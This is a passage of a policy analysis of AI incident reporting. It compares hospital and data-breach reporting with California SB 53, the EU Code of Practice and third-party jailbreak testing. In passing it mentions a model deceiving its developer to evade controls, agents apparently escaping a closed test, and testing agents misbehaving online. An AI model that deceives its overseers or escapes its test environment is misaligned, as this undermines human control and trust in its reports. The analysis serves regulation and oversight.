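This is evidence for deterrence, but the pressure came from publicity and the risk of attack, not from a fine. The publication dates were also not random, so some of the difference may reflect which vulnerabilities became public early. A confidential report to the AI Office puts no such pressure on a developer. UK AISI's published findings are more comparable to the disclosures studied here, although the institute can seldom publish the attack itself without helping attackers.

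It is easier to tell when software has been patched than when a model has been fixed. If a study counted blocking a single prompt as a fix, a developer would look fast even if variations of the prompt still worked. With so few developers, researchers would also struggle to separate the effect of publicity from one company's habits.

### Health care: most harm never reaches the form

Nobody has an independent count of what goes wrong with AI, but the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made one for hospital care. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 cases in which care had harmed a patient. They then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and received answers about 266 of them.

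HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals missed 49% of patient harm events. For another 16%, it was unclear whether the hospital had recorded the event, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff often did not regard the missed events as harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. An earlier study found that hospitals missed 86%, so recording seems to have improved.

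A second memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), followed the 94 events that hospitals had definitely recorded. Federal programmes or state laws required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, but the hospitals reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

That is 33% of the compulsory reports and 9% of the voluntary ones, which is some evidence for deterrence. However, the numbers are small, and the compulsory category contains different and often graver events. The voluntary figure also leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, which the investigators could not count because that information is legally protected. Hospitals may therefore have volunteered more than seven.

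Hospitals' failure to make compulsory reports is harder to excuse. They can lose 1% of certain Medicare payments if they do not routinely report some types of harm, yet they told state authorities about only one of the eight events that state rules required them to report. Two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

Some of this was probably honest confusion. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days later. Still, the mistake meant the hospital avoided reporting an infection, and an outsider who saw only the reports would not have known about it.

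Much of this applies to AI. A developer has to notice an event, recognise it as harm and decide that it meets the reporting threshold, and the developer can fail at any of these stages. A larger fine for not reporting mainly affects the last stage. To check the first two, officials would need an equivalent of the medical records, perhaps a random sample of the developer's monitoring data.

Even then, reviewers would need to agree on what to count. Doctors could usually identify an infection from a patient's chart, but one tester might record 40 versions of a jailbreak as one flaw while another records 40. Finding a flaw also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and fewer still led to improvements.

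### Data protection: does the size of the penalty matter?

US states adopted data breach notification laws at different times and with different terms, which lets researchers compare them. Bisogni and colleagues counted 1,502 breaches that became public in 2014 and 2015, and compared states while allowing for the number of companies in each industry:

- Where the state's attorney general published companies' notices, the number of publicly known breaches was 43% higher.
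- Where companies had to inform credit agencies, it was 34% higher.
- Where a company could stay silent after deciding that harm was unlikely, it was 21% lower.
- A cap on fines, or a right for customers to sue over a missing notice, made no significant difference.

The last result suggests that companies care more about exposure than about the exact penalty. But every state in the comparison had some penalty, so the study cannot show what would happen without one. The effect of publication is also partly due to how the researchers counted breaches. They included only breaches that had become public, so an attorney general who puts notices online raises the count even if companies don't send more of them.

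Like the AI Act's threshold, the exemption for unlikely harm leaves the first judgement to the company. Some of the missing 21% were presumably harmless breaches. Others may have been breaches that companies called harmless because it was convenient, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

Two studies found that data breach notification laws reduce reported identity theft. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of states that had not. It found that requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while basic laws, which require notice only to customers, cut them by 3–5%. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated a reduction of 6.1%.

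Kesari also found that forcing companies to disclose low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by about 5%. People who receive many warnings about low-risk breaches may start to ignore the important ones. Alternatively, the warnings may have prompted more victims to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), however, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the later misuse of data, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* Notification could help customers protect themselves without making companies more careful. That would explain part of the disagreement with studies that found a benefit, but not why misuse did not fall.

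Companies may also overestimate how much disclosure harms them. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, a US retailer from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

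The researchers found no such fall. The margin of error on their sales estimate is wide enough to include a drop of about 16%, but customer visits probably fell by no more than about 5%. The method would also miss a loss that affected all stores equally. AI developers may be at greater risk of losing customers, because a business that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a rival's without the travel that changing stores can involve.

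Kesari's result on reporting to regulators is the most encouraging one for the AI Office, which receives incident reports as a regulator. But a company that loses customer records usually knows whom to warn, and those customers can change their passwords or watch their accounts. When a developer discovers a jailbreak, there may be no identifiable victims to warn, and the public can do little to protect itself. There are also too few developers to make a comparison like those between US states.

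### Is "no admission of wrongdoing" enough protection?

The Commission's assurance that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing has some value, because a developer can report a suspected link between its model and a death without conceding that it caused the death or broke the law.

The protection for developers that report is much weaker than in aviation, because the AI Act does not stop the Commission from using a report against the company that filed it. Suppose a developer reports an attack and mentions that its engineers had known about the jailbreak for 70 days. The Commission could treat that as evidence that the developer had neglected its duty to reduce systemic risks, ask for the engineers' emails and impose a fine. Even without admitting wrongdoing, the developer would have told the Commission where to look. A cautious lawyer would therefore leave out when the engineers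 learned of the jailbreak, particularly as the Code does not require that date.

Under German data protection law, authorities need a company's consent to use its breach notification in proceedings to fine it. They can still investigate and rely on other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would give developers less reason to write vague reports, and would not excuse a developer whose negligence came to light in another way.

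Individuals also need their own protection. Staff who report breaches of the AI Act are legally protected from retaliation, but a near miss may not count as a breach. Outside researchers often cannot report anonymously. Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports, and only one of those three, Anthropic's, belongs to an AI developer.

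Full immunity for developers would go too far, because NASA's scheme protects pilots who make mistakes, not airlines that save money by ignoring faults. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies. It generally doesn't fine a company that discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and fully fixes the problem to the FAA's satisfaction. EU competition law is harsher, since the Commission can spare the first cartel member to confess and fine the rest.

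The FAA's arrangement would suit AI developers better, because companies that report a flaw avoid a fine but still have to fix it. However, the Commission would have to decide what counts as a full repair of a jailbreak, since a fix may only make the attack succeed less often. Without an agreed limit on how often the attack can still succeed, and an outside retest, the Commission would be waiving fines based only on the company's word that it had fixed the flaw.

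## Can legal duties and voluntary testing work together?

The EU and the US now both combine legal duties with voluntary measures. Three US states have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents, although federal testing remains voluntary. In the EU, developers must report incidents, but most of the rules on outside testers are in a code they need not sign.

### What three US states require

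California, New York and Illinois define a reportable event in much the same way, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG. The details of California's law come from the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Does a flaw without harm count? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | Only if the model deceives its developer to get round its controls | Report within 15 days; penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
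| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar events | Department of Financial Services | As in California | 72 hours to report in the original bill |
| Illinois' SB 315, enacted in mid-2026 | Similar events | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law | As in California | Annual audits from 2028 |

The 72-hour figure for New York comes from CCIA, an industry association, which compared the New York bill with SB 53 before the New York bill was amended. In California, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

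California's threshold for harm is much higher than the EU's. In the hypothetical jailbreak case, an attacker seriously injured twelve people with toxic gas, and the developer had 15 days to tell the AI Office. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it. The state defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and a customer's misuse of a model is not clearly a "loss of control". The theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

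The exception for deception is also narrow. It doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but it covers only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Much of what UK AISI finds would therefore fall outside the duty.

It is doubtful whether the law covered the agent attacks of 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation want a lower threshold so that developers must report incidents like these. In the Hugging Face case, California could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by breaking out of a closed test. OpenAI could reply that escaping is not the same as deceiving, and that the attack did not make a catastrophe more likely.

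The penalty is also small. In the earlier example of a developer weighing its options, reporting was cheaper if the chance of discovery was above 10%. With a fine of €1 million and the same €12 million cost of reporting, it would be cheaper only if that chance was above 92% (12/13). Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of a leading model must also report but does not face this penalty.

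California has two channels that the EU lacks or offers only in part. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident through the state's confidential portal, which the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In July 2025 no major developer was publishing such assessments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A summary could alert the state to a dangerous unreleased model before any harm occurs, which the EU's duty to report incidents cannot do.

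No count of the reports filed in California appears to be public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary. The summary will contain only anonymised totals, so it may show how many incidents the office reviewed but not whose models were involved or whether anyone fixed the problems.

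### Can Washington override the states?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has continued to oppose such laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that some state laws might still face a challenge under the order or the White House's policy framework for AI. As of early December, neither Congress nor a court appears to have blocked any of the three laws.

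If the state laws survive, they may set the standard for the whole country. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply everywhere with the strictest common standard, because they would find it impractical to run separate versions for different states.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document violates SB 53 if it then fails to do so. CAISI's guidance is voluntary, but California could use this provision to make future CAISI guidance on incident reports binding on the developers that opt for it.

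Another clause could have the opposite effect. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a CAISI testing agreement were a contract and barred a developer from disclosing a finding, the developer might not have to report it to California. The 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, so they probably would not count as contracts, but the terms of the newer agreements are not public.

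### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, but nobody can enforce it in court.

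An outside auditor could check whether a developer has fixed the flaws that institutes report to it. But an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it, and the accord gives the government no way to punish a developer that ignores its auditor's findings.

California law might supply the missing penalty. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover its use of outside assessors. Suppose a developer's framework promises that CAISI or an auditor will test every major model before release. If the developer skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though the promise was voluntary. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer to promise outside testing only "where appropriate". The developer can also withdraw the promise, but must publish the change and the reasons for it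 within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announced that it had fixed a jailbreak for biological weapons and UK AISI then published a retest in which the jailbreak still worked, California could use the retest as evidence in seeking a penalty. California has no testers as experienced as the institute's, so it would rely on the institute for this evidence.

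### The voluntary part of the EU's rules

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but not to let outsiders test them. Developers commit to outside testing by signing the Code of Practice. Christoph noted in May 2026 that Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed. He added that the Commission had promised signatories more trust and told others to expect more requests for information, which gives developers a reason to sign.

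Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks in addition to their own staff. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, evaluators should receive, as appropriate:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- its written reasoning and some of its internal calculations
- relevant training data and earlier test results
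- enough computing power, engineering help and time

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, twice as long as FAR.AI had to test ChatGPT Agent. Twenty business days would also fit within the 30 days of early access that the US executive order allows, so a developer that granted the full 30 days could run both sets of tests at once.

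A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model. Since few evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, developers could use the second exception often.

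After release, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they cannot normally block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. That is about 42 calendar days, close to the 45 days the CERT Coordination Center waits before publishing software vulnerabilities. A developer can insist on a longer delay if publication would materially increase systemic risk, as publishing a jailbreak for chemical weapons might.

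These protections conflict with some developers' terms. Anthropic, for example, has signed the Code, but its programme for dangerous jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose their findings without the company's consent. Anthropic could argue that these participants are not evaluators under the Code. The 30-day limit also does not protect anyone who discovers a jailbreak without being selected for either scheme.

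Signatories to the Code agree to provide secure channels through which third parties can report "security issues", but this provision is in the part on protecting models from theft and unauthorised access. It clearly covers a researcher who finds an unlocked server, but may not cover one who finds a jailbreak. Elsewhere the Code lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as ways to monitor a model after release. These are only examples, so a signatory can choose other methods.

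### Could an institute be the outside evaluator?

UK AISI seems to meet the Code's requirements for evaluators. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and the developer must not control its conclusions. The institute depends on developers for access, but so does every evaluator. The Code also requires expertise and sound information security. The AI Office might question the institute's security because its agents misbehaved on the open internet in July 2026, although the institute has since changed its procedures.

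CAISI also seems to qualify, because the definition concerns independence from the developer, not from a government. Its closeness to the White House would affect the credibility of its results more than its eligibility.

The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office. An institute might decline the role because it fears that developers would share less with testers whose results go to a regulator.

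If an institute did accept, some of its findings should reach the AI Office through the Model Report. A confidentiality agreement can allow the developer to leave out the institute's own report, but the developer would probably still have to disclose the findings, because the separate requirement to include all relevant test results has no such exception.

The developer must also explain whether input from outsiders, including governments, influenced its decision to release the model. That explanation might reveal a government's warning even if the developer did not choose that government's institute as its official evaluator.

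With GPT-6 Astra, a legal reporting duty could have given the AI Office voluntary test results before they were published. UK AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September, and on 28 September it published its findings about supply-chain attacks. If OpenAI put Astra on the EU market on the release date, its Model Report was due that day, or by 24 September if OpenAI used the maximum delay of 15 business days. The report should have included any relevant results OpenAI already had, so the AI Office should have received them at least four days before UK AISI published its findings. Nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can check whether it did.

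Findings from CAISI's classified tests would be harder to pass on, because an American developer could use the Code's national security exception to leave out the findings its government considered most serious.

### How findings cross borders

The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph writes that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. This should make results easier to compare. If one institute counts a jailbreak as successful when it works once in 100 attempts and another requires ten successes, the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But agreeing on how to test does not commit members to share the flaws they find.

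Governments have cooperated more closely in pairs. The UK and US signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024, and their institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The EU and the US set up a dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute in 2024. There appears to be no public agreement that would let the AI Office exchange confidential findings with the UK or US institute.

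Several confidentiality rules hinder such an exchange. The AI Act may not let the Commission share confidential information with the institutes, since they are not regulators. The institutes' agreements with developers probably also restrict what they can pass on. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to the federal government and state bodies, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments. If a developer reported an incident to California but not to the EU, the AI Office might never learn of it.

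The developer can remove many of these obstacles because most of the secrets are its own. Its testing contract could let UK AISI send findings to the AI Office. Such a clause would extend an existing practice, since the Code already lets outside evaluators directly give the Office details of their access and resources. The clause would not help with classified findings or a rival's secrets.

### Three proposals for combining them

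**Make outside testing compulsory.** On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for new laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would:

- set safety standards that all AI companies must follow
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- widen incident reporting
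- let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency

The new recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. An earlier draft of SB 53 also included annual audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. The new recommendations would not be binding unless the legislature passed them.

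The plan would add the legal consequences that the institutes' deep testing lacks. Its main drawback is the amount of skilled labour it would need. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year, and a separate team tests each model for each of the Code's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. At 20 business days per test, this would take 3,200 team-days a year, or about 15 teams working full-time. Retesting repaired flaws would take more time. To prepare for the demand, California has passed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that sets up a public register of AI auditors.

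*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, supports a gentler version in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies would verify their claims. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One contributor has since joined a government body, California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined an AI company, Anthropic.

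*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a reasonable objection to writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker objection to compulsory access, since testers could change their methods as often as they liked.

Bastians and Herbosch, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, want the EU's AI Office to interpret the duty to report incidents broadly, in line with its purpose, and to give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. They think uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the Office about the breach of the Australian health portal.

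This would be quick, because the EU would not have to amend the Act. But a developer fined under a broad reading could argue in court that the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, and it might win. An incentive such as a reduced fine would also weaken deterrence somewhat, though the Commission could limit this effect with conditions like those in the FAA's programme for airlines.

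**A single report should go to everyone who needs it.** FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system designed by Longpre and colleagues, already does part of this. Its form has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the type of flaw. This is a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted enough detail to act on.

The paper lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center among the collaborators, but not the AI Office or the two institutes. If all three joined, a researcher with a universal jailbreak could warn the affected companies, the regulator and the testers at the same time. The regulator could then ask each company what it had done, and the testers could check the answers.

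Sharing reports would give more recipients a working jailbreak, which would increase the risk of a leak. If each of eight recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% (1 − 0.99^8). The system could reduce this risk by sending the full method only to developers and testers and giving everyone else a summary. A shared form also would not oblige anyone to act on a report, so a legal duty would still be needed to make a reluctant developer fix the flaw.
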